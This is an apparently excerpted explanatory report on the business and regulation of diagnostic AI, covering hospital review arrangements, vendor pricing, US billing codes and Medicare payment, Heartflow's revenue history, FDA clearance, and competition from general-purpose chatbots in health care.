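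Splitting the cases between the software and the doctor would avoid many disagreements. In the example of 1,000 patients, suppose the software is confident about 700 and right about 690 of them. It would be right about 210 of the other 300, for a total of 900. If the doctor handles those 300 alone and gets 225 right, the total rises to 915, which is better than either the doctor or the software would do on all 1,000. If the doctor gets only 200 right, the total is 890, which is worse than using the software for everyone. The MASAI trial sorted mammograms in a similar way, though a radiologist still read every exam. Splitting works only if the software can flag the cases it is more likely to get wrong and the doctor is more accurate on those cases.

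Removing the doctor's review would preserve the software's full accuracy advantage, but patients would lose the protection of a doctor who spots its mistakes. For the questions in Chanda's study, removing review would have gained more correct answers than it lost, because doctors correctly resisted CORA in 31 cases but failed to adopt its correct answer in 61. A vendor would still need the much stronger safety evidence required for an autonomous product.

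Wu and colleagues expect hospitals to move from reviewing every AI output to auditing a sample, because doctors cannot keep up with the volume. They also tested whether a second AI model could do the reviewing. Teams of models from different companies gave better advice than a model that reviewed its own work, but only when a strong model made the final decision. These results suggest that AI could review outputs more cheaply than doctors, though nobody has shown that it would catch the errors that matter most in ordinary care.

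A hospital can estimate what the doctor's review adds before choosing among these arrangements. During a pilot, doctors would record their own diagnosis, look at the software's, and then record their final decision. Once follow-up or a biopsy had settled the diagnosis, the hospital could calculate how often its doctors accepted the software's advice when it was right and when it was wrong, and whether their final decisions were more accurate than the software alone.

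## Who pays for diagnostic AI, and which vendors earn revenue from it?

Hospitals and clinics, rather than the doctors who order the tests, usually pay vendors for diagnostic AI, and an insurer or government may reimburse them. Heartflow, a Californian company that analyses heart scans, charges for each test, and American insurers now widely reimburse that charge. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $72.9 million, up 57% from a year earlier, but it still made a loss.

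### How vendors charge

Vendors of diagnostic AI can charge in five main ways.

| Arrangement | Who pays the vendor | What the vendor's income depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Fee per test | A hospital or clinic, which bills an insurer under a billing code | Insurers' decisions, and how often doctors order the test |
| Subscription | A hospital, from its own budget | Managers seeing enough benefit to renew |
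| Public tender | A health service or screening programme | Winning the contract, often against cheaper rivals |
| Charge to the patient | The patient | People's willingness to pay for a test whose quality they can't judge |
| The vendor's own clinics | Whoever pays for care at the clinic | Running clinics well enough to keep what the software saves |

When a vendor charges per test, its revenue depends on how often the hospital uses the software. A hospital that does 20,000 eligible scans a year and runs $5 software on 60% of them pays the vendor $60,000. If its radiologists lose interest and run the software on only 20%, the vendor receives $20,000. Under a $60,000 annual subscription, the vendor would still receive the full amount, but the hospital would be paying $15 per scan analyzed and would probably not renew.

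Winning a tender can give a vendor a whole region's scans at once, while the losing vendors may have to wait years for another chance. If the buyer sets a minimum accuracy and then picks the lowest bid, a vendor gains nothing by exceeding the minimum.

A vendor with its own clinics keeps savings that it would otherwise share with customers. In the earlier mammography example, the hospital paid $5 per exam for autonomous software and saved $6 after paying that fee. A vendor that owned the imaging centre would keep all $11, before the cost of running the software, but it would also have to pay for scanners, staff and lawsuits.

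### A code, a price and coverage

An American vendor that wants insurers to pay for each test needs a billing code, a price and coverage. The code identifies the service on a claim form, and the price is what an insurer pays for that code. Coverage is the insurer's agreement to pay for the service for particular patients. Insurers can still reject most claims for a test that has a code and a price.

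The AMA issues the main set of codes. A new service may first get a temporary Category III code, which allows its use to be tracked but does not guarantee payment. A permanent Category I code has stricter conditions. According to Heartflow's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to US regulators for 2025, many doctors across the country must already perform the service, published research must support it, and any device it uses must have the necessary FDA clearance or approval. The first condition is hard for vendors to meet because doctors are slow to adopt a service that nobody pays for.

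Medicare sets its prices in annual rules, one for hospital outpatient departments and another for doctors' offices. Seven regional contractors make many of its coverage decisions. Private insurers decide for themselves, though many follow Medicare or use guidelines from companies that review medical claims. A vendor may therefore need dozens of separate agreements.

### Why a better diagnosis may earn a hospital nothing

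A hospital earns nothing extra for using diagnostic software that has no billing code of its own. The insurer pays the same fee for a CT scan, for example, whether or not software checks it. A more accurate diagnosis can even reduce the hospital's income if it shows that a patient does not need a procedure the hospital would have billed for.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital tests 1,000 patients with software that costs $50 per patient. The results spare 50 of them a procedure that costs the hospital $1,500 to perform and for which the insurer pays $2,000. The table shows the effect on the hospital's finances.

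| How the hospital is paid | Fees for the software | Cost of the software | Effect of 50 fewer procedures | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fee for each service, but none for the software | $0 | −$50,000 | −$25,000 | −$75,000 |
| A fee for each service, including $80 for the software | $80,000 | −$50,000 | −$25,000 | +$5,000 |
| A fixed budget for all its patients' care | $0 | −$50,000 | +$75,000 | +$25,000 |

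Under the first arrangement, the insurer saves $100,000 while the hospital that bought the software loses $75,000. An $80 fee would leave both better off. A hospital with a fixed budget doesn't need a billing code because it keeps what it saves.

The example assumes that the hospital can't fill the 50 empty slots. If other patients are waiting for the same procedure, the hospital loses no income by sparing the first 50 patients, and it may earn more by using software that selects patients better. Heartflow makes this argument to hospitals.

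### How Heartflow came to be paid

Heartflow's main product, FFRCT, starts with a CT scan of the arteries that supply the heart. The scan shows where an artery has narrowed, but not how much the narrowing restricts blood flow. Doctors can measure that directly by threading a wire into the artery. FFRCT estimates the same value by building a 3D model of the patient's arteries and simulating the flow through them. The result runs from 1.0 for no restriction to 0.0 for a complete blockage, and a value of 0.80 or below supports treatment with a stent or bypass.

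The company began in 2007. Its NXT trial compared FFRCT with the wire measurement in 484 arteries of 254 patients. FFRCT classified 86% of the arteries correctly, compared with 65% for the scan alone. The reference standard was a physical measurement, so the result did not depend on a panel of doctors agreeing about images. The FDA authorised FFRCT through the De Novo route in November 2014, and sales began the next year.

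Medicare set a price three years later. In July 2017 the AMA granted FFRCT temporary codes, and AJMC lists Anthem, Blue Shield of California and several other insurers that agreed to cover the test at about that time. In November, Heartflow (2017) announced that Medicare would pay hospitals $1,450.50 per test from January 2018. Investors then put $240 million into the company. Discoveries in Health Policy (2018), a blog about Medicare, jokingly credited the investment to Heartflow's nine-page letter to the agency. The blog also noted that the ruling dealt with coding and payment and left Medicare coverage unclear. One regional contractor's policy on heart imaging explicitly did not address Heartflow.

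The 2021 chest pain guideline from the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association gave the CT scan the strongest class of recommendation for certain patients with no known coronary disease, based on the highest grade of evidence. It gave FFRCT, the analysis Heartflow sells, a moderate recommendation based on moderate evidence. The support for the scan may have been worth more to Heartflow than the support for FFRCT, since the company can only sell its analysis for patients who have had a scan. Cardiovascular Business' *Heartflow reports significant revenue growth as CCTA sees wider adoption* (2026) dates the company's increasing success from this guideline.

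The largest trial of FFRCT that Heartflow sponsored, PRECISE, followed in 2023. It randomised 2,103 patients at 65 centres to either a CT scan with FFRCT or the tests their doctors would usually choose. Of the patients who had a catheter examination of their arteries, 71.9% in the FFRCT group went on to treatment, compared with 30.5% in the other group. Catheter examinations that led to no treatment fell by 69%. Patients benefit from avoiding an unnecessary invasive examination, but these results do not show that they lived longer or had fewer heart attacks. In August 2026, Heartflow (2026) reported that FUSION, an independent, government-funded trial, also found that FFRCT cut unnecessary invasive procedures by nearly half.

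From the PRECISE results, Heartflow calculated that a hospital's catheter laboratory would earn 20% more net revenue on average. The company also presents evidence that FFRCT saves insurers money. In PLATFORM, a non-randomised study of 584 patients, costs over a year were 32% lower with FFRCT, mostly because patients avoided unnecessary catheter examinations. The two claims are hard to reconcile for the same patients, since hospitals usually lose the income that insurers save. Both could be true if the savings came from other providers, such as clinics that do stress tests. FORECAST, a British randomised trial, found that FFRCT reduced catheter examinations but did not significantly reduce costs.

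FFRCT received a permanent billing code, 75580, in January 2024, and Heartflow estimates that about 99% of Americans with health insurance now have an insurer with a coverage policy for it. Hospitals can bill for both FFRCT and the scan because the two have separate codes, according to a coding guide from Heartflow (2025). In November 2024, Medicare decided to raise its payment to hospitals for the scan from $175 to $357.13, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Heartflow, a leader in AI-powered imaging evaluations, files for IPO*. That gave hospitals a reason to do more of the scans Heartflow depends on. The company's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 8 August 2025, and the flotation raised $364.2 million before costs (Heartflow (2025)).

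### Heartflow's revenue and losses

The annual figures below come from the company's annual report. The figures for the latest quarter come from Wallace's *What Heartflow (HTFL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (2026) and Quartr's *Heartflow Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026). The average is revenue divided by the number of analyses.

| Period | Revenue | Analyses sold | Average revenue per analysis | Net loss |
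|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $87.2 million | 89,398 | $975 | $95.7 million |
| 2024 | $125.8 million | 134,617 | $935 | $96.4 million |
| 2025 | $176.0 million | 198,340 | $888 | $116.8 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $72.9 million | 98,155 | $743 | $11.5 million |

Heartflow's average revenue per analysis fell through 2025 because the company sold more to doctors' offices, which pay less than hospitals, and gave larger rebates to customers who ordered more. In 2026, sales of a second, cheaper product lowered the average further. The company now expects full-year revenue of $262 million to $264 million, up from a March forecast of at most $222 million.

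Heartflow's product costs more to deliver than most software because staff check the model of each patient's arteries and correct any errors. Each analysis cost about $206 to produce in 2025 and about $122 in the third quarter of 2026. The cost fell partly because of automation and partly because more customers order both products for the same scan.

Selling is a much larger expense. Heartflow spent $134.3 million on sales, marketing and administration in 2025, about twice what it spent on research and development (Heartflow, 2026). By the end of that year, its accumulated losses had reached $1.09 billion. Few vendors could raise enough money to survive such losses while waiting for insurers to agree to pay.

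The operating loss, excluding share-based pay, fell from $11.1 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $5.0 million in the latest quarter. Net loss exaggerates the improvement, because $32.1 million of the earlier quarter's $50.9 million net loss was an accounting charge caused by a rise in the company's share price. Managers expect the business to generate cash by mid-2028.

In October 2025, the US Department of Justice demanded documents and testimony from Heartflow about its sales activities and its financial arrangements with hospitals and doctors, as part of an investigation under laws against kickbacks and false claims. Heartflow says it is cooperating and can't predict the outcome. Any vendor that charges by the test has to be careful about offering rebates for ordering more tests, because they may look like payments for referring patients.

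### Plaque analysis before and after payment

Heartflow's second product is the clearest evidence of how payment affects a vendor's revenue. It measures plaque, the deposits of fat, calcium and other material that narrow the arteries, and the FDA cleared it in October 2022. In a 2024 study of 237 patients, its measurements of total plaque showed 95% agreement with those from an ultrasound probe inside the artery. But FFRCT still brought in 98% of the company's revenue in 2025, so plaque analysis brought in at most about $3.5 million.

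Most of Medicare's regional contractors agreed to cover plaque analysis in autumn 2024. UnitedHealthcare and Cigna began covering it on 1 October 2025. In January 2026, Aetna became the fourth large national insurer to cover it, according to Heartflow's *News Releases*. A permanent billing code, 75577, took effect that month, and Medicare pays about $950 to $1,026 per test under it.

Sales then rose quickly. American revenue from plaque analysis was $11.8 million in the third quarter of 2026, and Heartflow expects $36 million to $37 million for the year, at least ten times the 2025 figure. The product was used at 489 American sites at the start of the year, and Heartflow expects about 1,300 by the end. Wallace reports that about 82% of insured Americans now have an insurer that covers it. Payment may not explain the whole increase, because Heartflow released an improved version in 2025 and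 its sales staff were waiting for insurers to cover it. Still, the product earned little in its first three years on the market, and most of Medicare's contractors covered it during the third, so Medicare coverage alone was evidently not enough to raise sales much.

Heartflow does not publish the price of a plaque analysis, but its financial results allow an estimate. If its other analyses still earned $850 to $930 each in the third quarter of 2026, close to the 2025 average, it sold about 26,000 to 32,000 plaque analyses at roughly $360 to $450 each. At those prices, a hospital that bills Medicare about $1,000 would keep more than half of the payment before its own costs. Heartflow's contracts include scheduled price increases, so its share of the payment may grow.

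Insurers agreed to pay for plaque analysis before anyone had shown that it improved patients' health. Heartflow credits its DECODE study with helping to secure Medicare coverage. In that study, three cardiologists agreed on a treatment plan for each of 100 patients, using the patient's history and the scan, then changed the plan for 66 of them after seeing the plaque analysis. The study did not test whether the new plans were better. A later registry, DECIDE, found that doctors also changed patients' actual care in just over half of cases.

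DECIDE's one-year results came after the insurers' decisions. Among more than 6,000 patients, those whose doctors used plaque analysis had 34% fewer major cardiovascular events and half the rate of heart attacks. Within 90 days, 50% of them had reached their cholesterol target, compared with 35% of the others. But patients were matched on recorded characteristics, not assigned at random, so the plaque-analysis group may have been healthier or had more attentive doctors. Cholesterol drugs usually reduce heart attacks by less than half in their first year, even when everyone takes them, so better cholesterol control in an extra 15 of every 100 patients is unlikely to have halved the rate.

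The new code describes a type of service, so customers of Heartflow's rivals, such as Cleerly and Elucid, can also bill under it if those companies' products for analysing heart scans qualify. One company's success in getting a code can make the next company's job easier, as with a new category of device at the FDA.

### What did accuracy, trials, guidelines and payment each contribute?

Accuracy got both products through the FDA and was part of the case to insurers. But the main accuracy results for FFRCT date from 2014, and revenue was still only $87.2 million in 2023, so accuracy does not explain the timing of revenue.

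The best evidence of better health is for the CT scan rather than Heartflow's software. In SCOT-HEART, a randomised trial of 4,146 people in Scotland, the rate of non-fatal heart attack or death from coronary heart disease over five years was 41% lower among those who had a CT scan in addition to standard care. Most of the difference was in non-fatal heart attacks, and deaths from all causes were about equal in the two groups. Heartflow benefited because the trial strengthened the case for the scan. A vendor whose product depends on an established test can benefit from outcome trials run by others, but it can also lose its market if doctors switch to a different test.

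Payment changes may have increased Heartflow's sales of FFRCT analyses. The number sold rose by 33% in the two quarters after the permanent code took effect in January 2024, compared with 14% in the two quarters before. It rose by 28% in the first half of 2025, when the higher payment for the scan applied, compared with 14% in the previous two quarters. Sales might grow faster in the first half of every year, although Heartflow says that winter weather and insurance deductibles tend to hold back the first quarter. Heartflow was also hiring sales staff and adding hospitals throughout.

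The revenue can't be divided among these causes, because the trials supported the guideline and both helped persuade insurers. The plaque product suggests that once a product is accurate enough, broad insurance coverage largely determines when it starts to earn revenue. But professional opinion was changing at the same time. BioWorld reports that professional statements once called AI plaque analysis "an emerging technology" and now treat it as a defined option in managing heart disease.

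### Useful products that earn little

Heartflow generally doesn't charge for RoadMap, a tool that marks narrowed arteries on the scan to help doctors read it. In a company study, RoadMap cut reading time by about 25% and reduced disagreement between doctors by about 40%. Heartflow includes it to keep customers and encourage them to order the paid analyses, and it plans to do the same with PCI Navigator, a tool for planning stent procedures. A company that sold only a reading aid like RoadMap would have to compete with a free one.

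Software that predicts disease from retinal photographs, one of Topol's examples of a neglected tool, is harder to bill for. Heartflow's customers can bill for a patient with chest pain, but most people who have an eye exam have no symptoms of heart or kidney disease. By law, Medicare pays mainly for the diagnosis and treatment of illness, and covers screening tests only under specific provisions. An optometrist who buys the software would therefore usually have to absorb the cost or charge the patient.

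The optometrist also can't do much with the result. If the software predicts a high risk of heart disease, another doctor has to see the patient, repeat some tests and decide on treatment. That doctor may already know the risk from the patient's age, blood pressure and cholesterol. To persuade an insurer, a vendor would need to show that adding the retinal prediction to those cheap measurements changes treatment, and preferably that patients benefit. Even Heartflow, despite its existing evidence, planned three new randomised trials in high-risk people without symptoms before trying to sell to that market.

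A billing code alone would not guarantee vendors revenue. Autonomous eye exams such as IDx-DR have had one since 2021 but generate few claims, perhaps partly because of the cost of the camera. By contrast, a hospital with a CT scanner can order an analysis from Heartflow without buying any equipment.

### How Medicare pays for software

Medicare has mostly set prices for AI one product at a time. Its formula for paying doctors' offices starts from the staff time, supplies and equipment a service needs, and a vendor's charge for each analysis does not fit neatly into any of these categories. In its rule for 2026, Medicare asked for comments on how to pay for software as a service, according to HFMA's *Healthcare Reimbursement News*.

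Medicare's administrators released the proposed rule for 2027 on 14 July 2026. In it they requested information, with comments due by 14 September, on how the coding system should work and how Medicare should value the services in it, according to Hananoki, Bucshon and Franco (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight. A change to either would affect every code, so this could matter more to vendors than any single product's price. The proposal would also slightly reduce the base rates from which Medicare calculates doctors' fees.

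When Medicare pays for diagnostic software under the doctors' fee schedule, it generally has to offset the new spending by lowering payments for other services, so doctors who never use AI help pay for those who do. The American Medical Association (2026) quotes a warning from Medicare's trustees that fee increases are not expected to keep pace with doctors' costs. Doctors in specialties that don't use the software therefore have a financial reason to oppose high prices for it, however accurate it is.

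Medicare bases many of its hospital payments on the costs that hospitals report, which can hurt a vendor unexpectedly. In July 2025, Medicare proposed 2026 rates that would have cut payment for the group of services that includes FFRCT by up to 15%. Heartflow warns that coding errors or lower costs for other services in the group can reduce the payment. If a vendor offers discounts to win customers, hospitals may also report lower costs, and Medicare may later pay them less.

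### A public purchaser in Britain

The National Health Service pays for both the tests and the treatment that follows them, so in principle it keeps the savings from a better diagnosis. NICE assesses whether a product is worth its cost to the whole health service, whereas an American vendor has to satisfy the hospital and the insurer separately. NICE selected FFRCT for assessment in December 2014, within weeks of the FDA's authorisation, and recommended it in 2017.

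A single public purchaser can simplify a sale, but it has more power to hold down the price, and its approval does not guarantee that hospitals will use the product much. Heartflow has its own sales teams in Britain, Japan and parts of the European Union, and its products are approved for sale in several other countries. Its revenue from outside the United States, together with some minor other income, was $4.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, about 7% of total revenue.

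## Do general-purpose models threaten specialist vendors?

General-purpose models are a serious threat to vendors that sell diagnostic advice based on written information, because doctors and patients can already get similar advice from chatbots for little or nothing. Vendors whose software reads medical images have more protection, since American law treats such software as a medical device regardless of who makes it. But they could also lose income if software more accurate than doctors becomes common and cheap.

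### What happens to prices when every product is accurate

Developers used to build a separate model for each finding, using scans labelled for that purpose. A foundation model learns general patterns from a very large dataset, and developers can then adapt it to many tasks with less work. As more companies gain access to such models, fewer can charge extra for accuracy.

A hospital has no reason to pay a vendor more than this:

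highest price = rival's price + extra value of the vendor's product over the rival's

In an example with invented figures, accurate software is worth $10 a scan to a hospital and costs the vendor $0.50 a scan to run. A vendor with no rival could charge almost $10. If a rival charges $1 for software worth $9 to the hospital, the first vendor can charge no more than $2. If the two products are equally good, competition pushes both prices toward $0.50. The software is as useful as before, but the hospital keeps nearly all of its value.

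Hospitals would therefore gain first. Where Medicare pays a fixed fee for an analysis, a hospital that buys the analysis more cheaply keeps the difference. Medicare might gain later by cutting its payments if hospitals reported lower costs. Patients would gain if lower prices made tests available to people who don't get them now. Topol suggests software could report the risk of more than 15 conditions from a retinal photograph for about $1, or for free.

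A vendor that lowers its price may not be able to make up the lost revenue by selling more. In the earlier revenue illustration, the vendor earns $6 million by charging $5 for each of 1.2 million tests. If it cut its price to $1, hospitals would have to run its software on 6 million of the 10 million eligible tests for it to earn the same amount.

Most vendors of image-reading AI have little revenue to lose to general-purpose models. Signify Research estimates that the global market was worth about $749 million in 2024 and that most sales came from three or four uses, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology AI vendors shift focus to workflow integration and enterprise value*. These uses include stroke triage and the two kinds of heart-scan analysis that Heartflow sells. Heartflow's revenue that year equaled about a sixth of the total. The products that sell well help with urgent cases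 or have a billing code, so most other vendors earned little from accuracy even before general-purpose models could compete with them.

### Why a model is not yet a product

FDA clearance applies to a finished device and its intended use, so a company cannot get a foundation model cleared once and then sell it for any diagnosis. It has to test the model separately for each new use.

Suppose a vendor wants to detect 20 findings. Training a separate model for each finding costs $3 million, and testing it for the FDA costs another $1 million, for a total of $80 million. A foundation model costs $20 million to train and $0.5 million to adapt to each finding, but testing still costs $1 million per finding. The total falls to $50 million, and testing's share of it rises from 25% to 40%.

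A vendor may not need to train its own foundation model. Imaging Technology News' *New AI Model for Chest CT Exams Now Available from HOPPR* (2026) reports that HOPPR offers development teams a model that describes the lungs, heart, bones and other parts of a chest CT scan in words. A small vendor using such a model would spend most of its money on evidence. That would help new companies enter the market, but it would also reduce costs for existing vendors.

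Existing vendors also have contracts with hospitals and connections to their computer systems. Aidoc, whose software has analysed more than 120 million patient cases, can offer a new product to the nearly 2,000 hospitals that already use it. Umar Ahmed, an analyst at Signify, told Radiology Business that marketplaces where hospitals can choose products from many vendors have not become as dominant as people expected, partly because individual products are hard to notice there. Vendors are assembling suites of products instead. One such vendor, DeepHealth, belongs to RadNet, a large American chain of imaging centres, and can test its software there before selling it to others.

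AI companies are gaining access to hospital systems too. Since September 2026, hospitals have been able to connect ChatGPT to patient records in Epic, a widely used record system, according to OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026). The launch partners include HCA Healthcare, Cedars-Sinai and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. The connection gives ChatGPT notes, laboratory results and medication lists, so it threatens vendors that work with text more than vendors that work with scans.

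Responsibility for errors protects existing vendors less than they might hope. a2z Radiology, which sells triage software, leaves clinicians responsible for viewing the full images, and OpenAI leaves them responsible for all care decisions. A specialist vendor would have an advantage over a chatbot here only if it agreed to pay for its software's mistakes.

### How far vendors have moved to broad models

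Several vendors now build on foundation models or cover many findings at once, but the products the FDA has cleared cover much less than the models could.

| Product | What it does | Status in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| DeepHealth's Chest XRay | Marks four categories of abnormality on chest X-rays | 510(k) clearance, announced September 2026 |
| a2z Radiology's three triage products | Flag 26 suspected findings on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis | All cleared, the third announced in November 2026 |
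| Aidoc's CARE triage for body CT | Flags scans with suspected urgent findings | Cleared in January 2026 |
| Aidoc's First Read | Drafts text for chest X-ray reports | Breakthrough designation, announced June 2026 |
| Harrison.ai's draft reporting | Drafts radiology reports | Breakthrough designation, announced November 2026; for investigational use only |

DeepHealth trained its foundation model on a large number of chest X-rays, and European customers already use the model to analyse more than 2.8 million exams a year. The FDA clearance covers nodules, consolidation (areas where something other than air fills the lung), abnormalities in the centre of the chest, and problems around the lungs such as a collapsed lung, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). The company expects the model to help it add further findings more quickly, but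 it will still have to satisfy the FDA about them.

a2z has expanded its coverage one device at a time. Its three products cover seven, ten and nine findings, and each device's findings had their own definitions and performance tests, as Imaging Technology News' *a2z Radiology Receives FDA Approval of a2z-Omni-Triage* (2026) reports. All three are triage products, so a2z did not have to show that doctors interpret scans better with them.

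Unlike an alert, a draft report in effect covers everything on the scan, because a radiologist may take a draft that doesn't mention a fracture to mean that there isn't one. Harrison.ai's version also uses earlier scans and the patient's history. In a pilot study, showing radiologists a draft reduced reporting time by 49%, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company press release. At the $20 per reading in the earlier mammography example, that would save almost $10 per exam, enough to pay for software while keeping the radiologist.

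Harrison.ai also reports that its drafts contained 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed, averaged over 14 important findings. This figure doesn't show how many false findings the drafts added, or whether radiologists kept the correct findings. Radiologists who work twice as fast may check less carefully, so a larger study should measure errors in the final reports as well as time.

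### Breakthrough designation is not clearance

Breakthrough designation gives a vendor more contact with the FDA and priority review of its application, but it does not permit the vendor to sell the device. According to the FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program*, a device may qualify if it could provide more effective treatment or diagnosis of a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition and meets at least one further criterion. A vendor requests the designation before applying to market the device, which must still meet the usual standards of safety and effectiveness.

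By 30 June 2026, the FDA had granted 1,320 designations and authorised 210 of the devices for sale, or about 16%. The 16% is not a success rate, because many vendors with recent designations are still developing or testing their products. The 210 include IDx-DR, Aidoc's CARE triage product and two products from Harrison.ai. Harrison.ai contrasts its record of two clearances from four designations with the 16%, but four devices are too few for a reliable estimate of its chances with draft reports.

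### How doctors and patients use chatbots

Doctors and patients already ask medical questions of AI products that regulators haven't cleared. The best recent figures on doctors come from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which questioned 1,692 American physicians in January and February. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* reports that 81% of physicians use AI professionally. In the survey, that figure combines the 72% who use AI for at least one task in their practice with the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers.

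| Task | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of patients' charts | 12% | 28% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Use of AI to summarize research tripled, while its use to help with diagnosis grew much less. The survey covers all kinds of AI, so the 17% may include doctors who use cleared imaging software. Diagnostic use could still catch up, since 45% of doctors who thought AI help with diagnosis was relevant to their practice already used it or expected to by the end of 2026.

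More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, up from 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Many apparently don't tell their doctors. In one survey, 30% of physicians thought most of their patients used AI for health questions, but only 8% said most had told them so.

### What AI companies sell, and how they charge

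OpenAI and Anthropic both launched health products in January 2026, and OpenAI has since added more.

| Product | Users | How the company charges |
|---|---|---|
| Health in ChatGPT | American adults | Included in free and paid plans |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | Verified American doctors, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists | Free |
| ChatGPT for Healthcare | Hospitals and other health organisations | Contracts through OpenAI's sales team |
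| Claude's health-record features | American patients | Included in paid Pro and Max subscriptions |

OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how patients can connect their medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT, which can then, for example, compare a new test result with old ones. Paying users get a stronger model than free users. The feature launched on the web and iPhones and reached Mac and Android in November, according to Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026).

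OpenAI offers clinicians a free version of ChatGPT for drafting letters, searching medical literature and working through possible diagnoses, according to its *ChatGPT for Clinicians*. The hospital version adds central controls and connections to the hospital's own data. In November, OpenAI added more than 20 healthcare plugins and agents that can operate other software, according to Pennic's *HLTH26* (2026). Anthropic sells Claude for Healthcare to health systems and insurers. Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26* describes it as Anthropic's existing models with connections to medical databases and coding systems.

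OpenAI gives individual doctors diagnostic advice for free, so the price has already fallen to zero for companies that sell it to them. OpenAI can afford this because it earns money from hospitals and subscribers, and the free product may lead doctors to ask their hospitals for the paid one. It also sells its models to health software companies such as Abridge and Ambience, so it can earn money even when a specialist company wins the customer.

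### Which uses fall outside the device rules

In 2016, Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device to exclude some software that helps health professionals make decisions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that this exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or signals. The FDA revised its interpretation of the exemption in January 2026. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* says that software is probably exempt if it relies on ordinary clinical information, offers options and makes its reasoning clear enough for a clinician to evaluate.

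| Use | Likely position |
|---|---|
| A doctor enters written notes and receives several possible diagnoses with reasons | Outside the device rules |
| Software turns a radiologist's written findings into a summary with one recommended diagnosis | The FDA may choose not to enforce the device rules if a clinician reviews the result |
| Software interprets the scan itself | Medical device |
| Software tells a doctor to act immediately | Medical device |
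| A patient asks what is causing a symptom | The exemption for professionals does not apply; other FDA policies do |

The second row is new. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a doctor a single answer instead of a list of options was a device, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency does not say how developers should decide whether only one option is appropriate.

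Vendors of text-based advice therefore compete with chatbots that need no clearance, while a chatbot company that wants to sell scan interpretation faces the same rules as DeepHealth. The FDA cannot remove the limit on images by reinterpreting the exemption, because the limit is in the statute.

Patients' use depends largely on the product's intended purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* states that the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". That wording may help keep the product outside medical device rules, but would also make it hard to ask an insurer to pay for a diagnosis.

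### Does the spread of chatbots show that evidence is unnecessary?

Even if hundreds of millions of people use chatbots for health questions without proof that patients benefit, a diagnostic vendor may still have to pay for a trial, because its output is used differently. A doctor who looks up a guideline with a chatbot can check the source and still makes the decision. The chatbot company doesn't charge for that particular answer, and it tells the doctor to verify it. When a hospital buys a diagnosis, whoever treats the patient based on it, whoever pays for it and whoever is responsible for a mistake all have a reason to ask for evidence.

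The doctors who use AI also want evidence. In the American Medical Association's survey, 88% said it was important that a trusted body validate a tool's safety and effectiveness and monitor it over time. Half said they look for peer-reviewed research, and 40% said they look for American clinical trials. They were comfortable with patients using AI for questions about medicines, but almost half would rarely or never want patients to use it to interpret radiology results.

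People sometimes act on medical advice from chatbots. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) describes a woman in San Francisco whose mother in Indonesia had suddenly lost her vision. After a warning from ChatGPT that the cause could be dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke, the mother checked her blood pressure, found it was high and sought hospital admission. A Florida pastor is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice delayed treatment for a pulmonary embolism, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS*. Neither case shows whether chatbots do more good than harm overall.

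The limited research gives reason for caution. Topol cites a test with simulated patients in which ChatGPT Health made serious errors about who needed emergency care, including in cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. He also cites a randomised trial in which members of the public did poorly on ten medical scenarios even with a language model's help. Newer models may do better, but the trial result may partly reflect how people describe symptoms and interpret answers, which a better model would not necessarily fix.

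OpenAI collects evidence for its hospital product. Physicians gave 4,363 ratings of ChatGPT's responses based on patient records, and 99.1% of the ratings were "safe". At that rate, if a hospital's staff asked 10,000 similar questions about patient records a day, about 90 of the answers would not be rated safe. That may be acceptable for summaries that a clinician checks, but the ratings don't measure whether patients' health improved.

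Chatbot companies have won many users without outcome trials, but this doesn't show that insurers will pay for a diagnosis without evidence or that a hospital will act on one without a doctor's review.

### Are new entrants or existing vendors winning?

The best argument for general-purpose models is convenience. A hospital that already pays for ChatGPT or Claude could use one contract and one connection to its records for many tasks, instead of buying dozens of separate products. These models are also approaching radiologists' accuracy on difficult images, though the models' confidence is less reliable. An AI company with enough money could choose a few valuable uses, run the required tests and apply for clearance as any vendor does.

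Existing vendors can respond by putting better models into products that hospitals already use. They know how to run the tests, and some have billing codes or evidence from trials. For a company that reads scans, the most immediate threat is probably another vendor with a broader cleared product, such as a2z or Aidoc, rather than a chatbot. A vendor is in the weakest position if it has one algorithm, no billing code and no evidence that it saves time or helps patients, because a larger rival could include the same function in a suite at no extra charge.

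An application from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to sell image interpretation in the United States would clearly signal a move into the specialist vendors' main market. If the FDA cleared a product that drafts reports, that would show it will accept a broad claim, and the number of findings covered would show how broad. If only existing vendors obtained such clearances, that would suggest their experience with testing and regulation still protects them.

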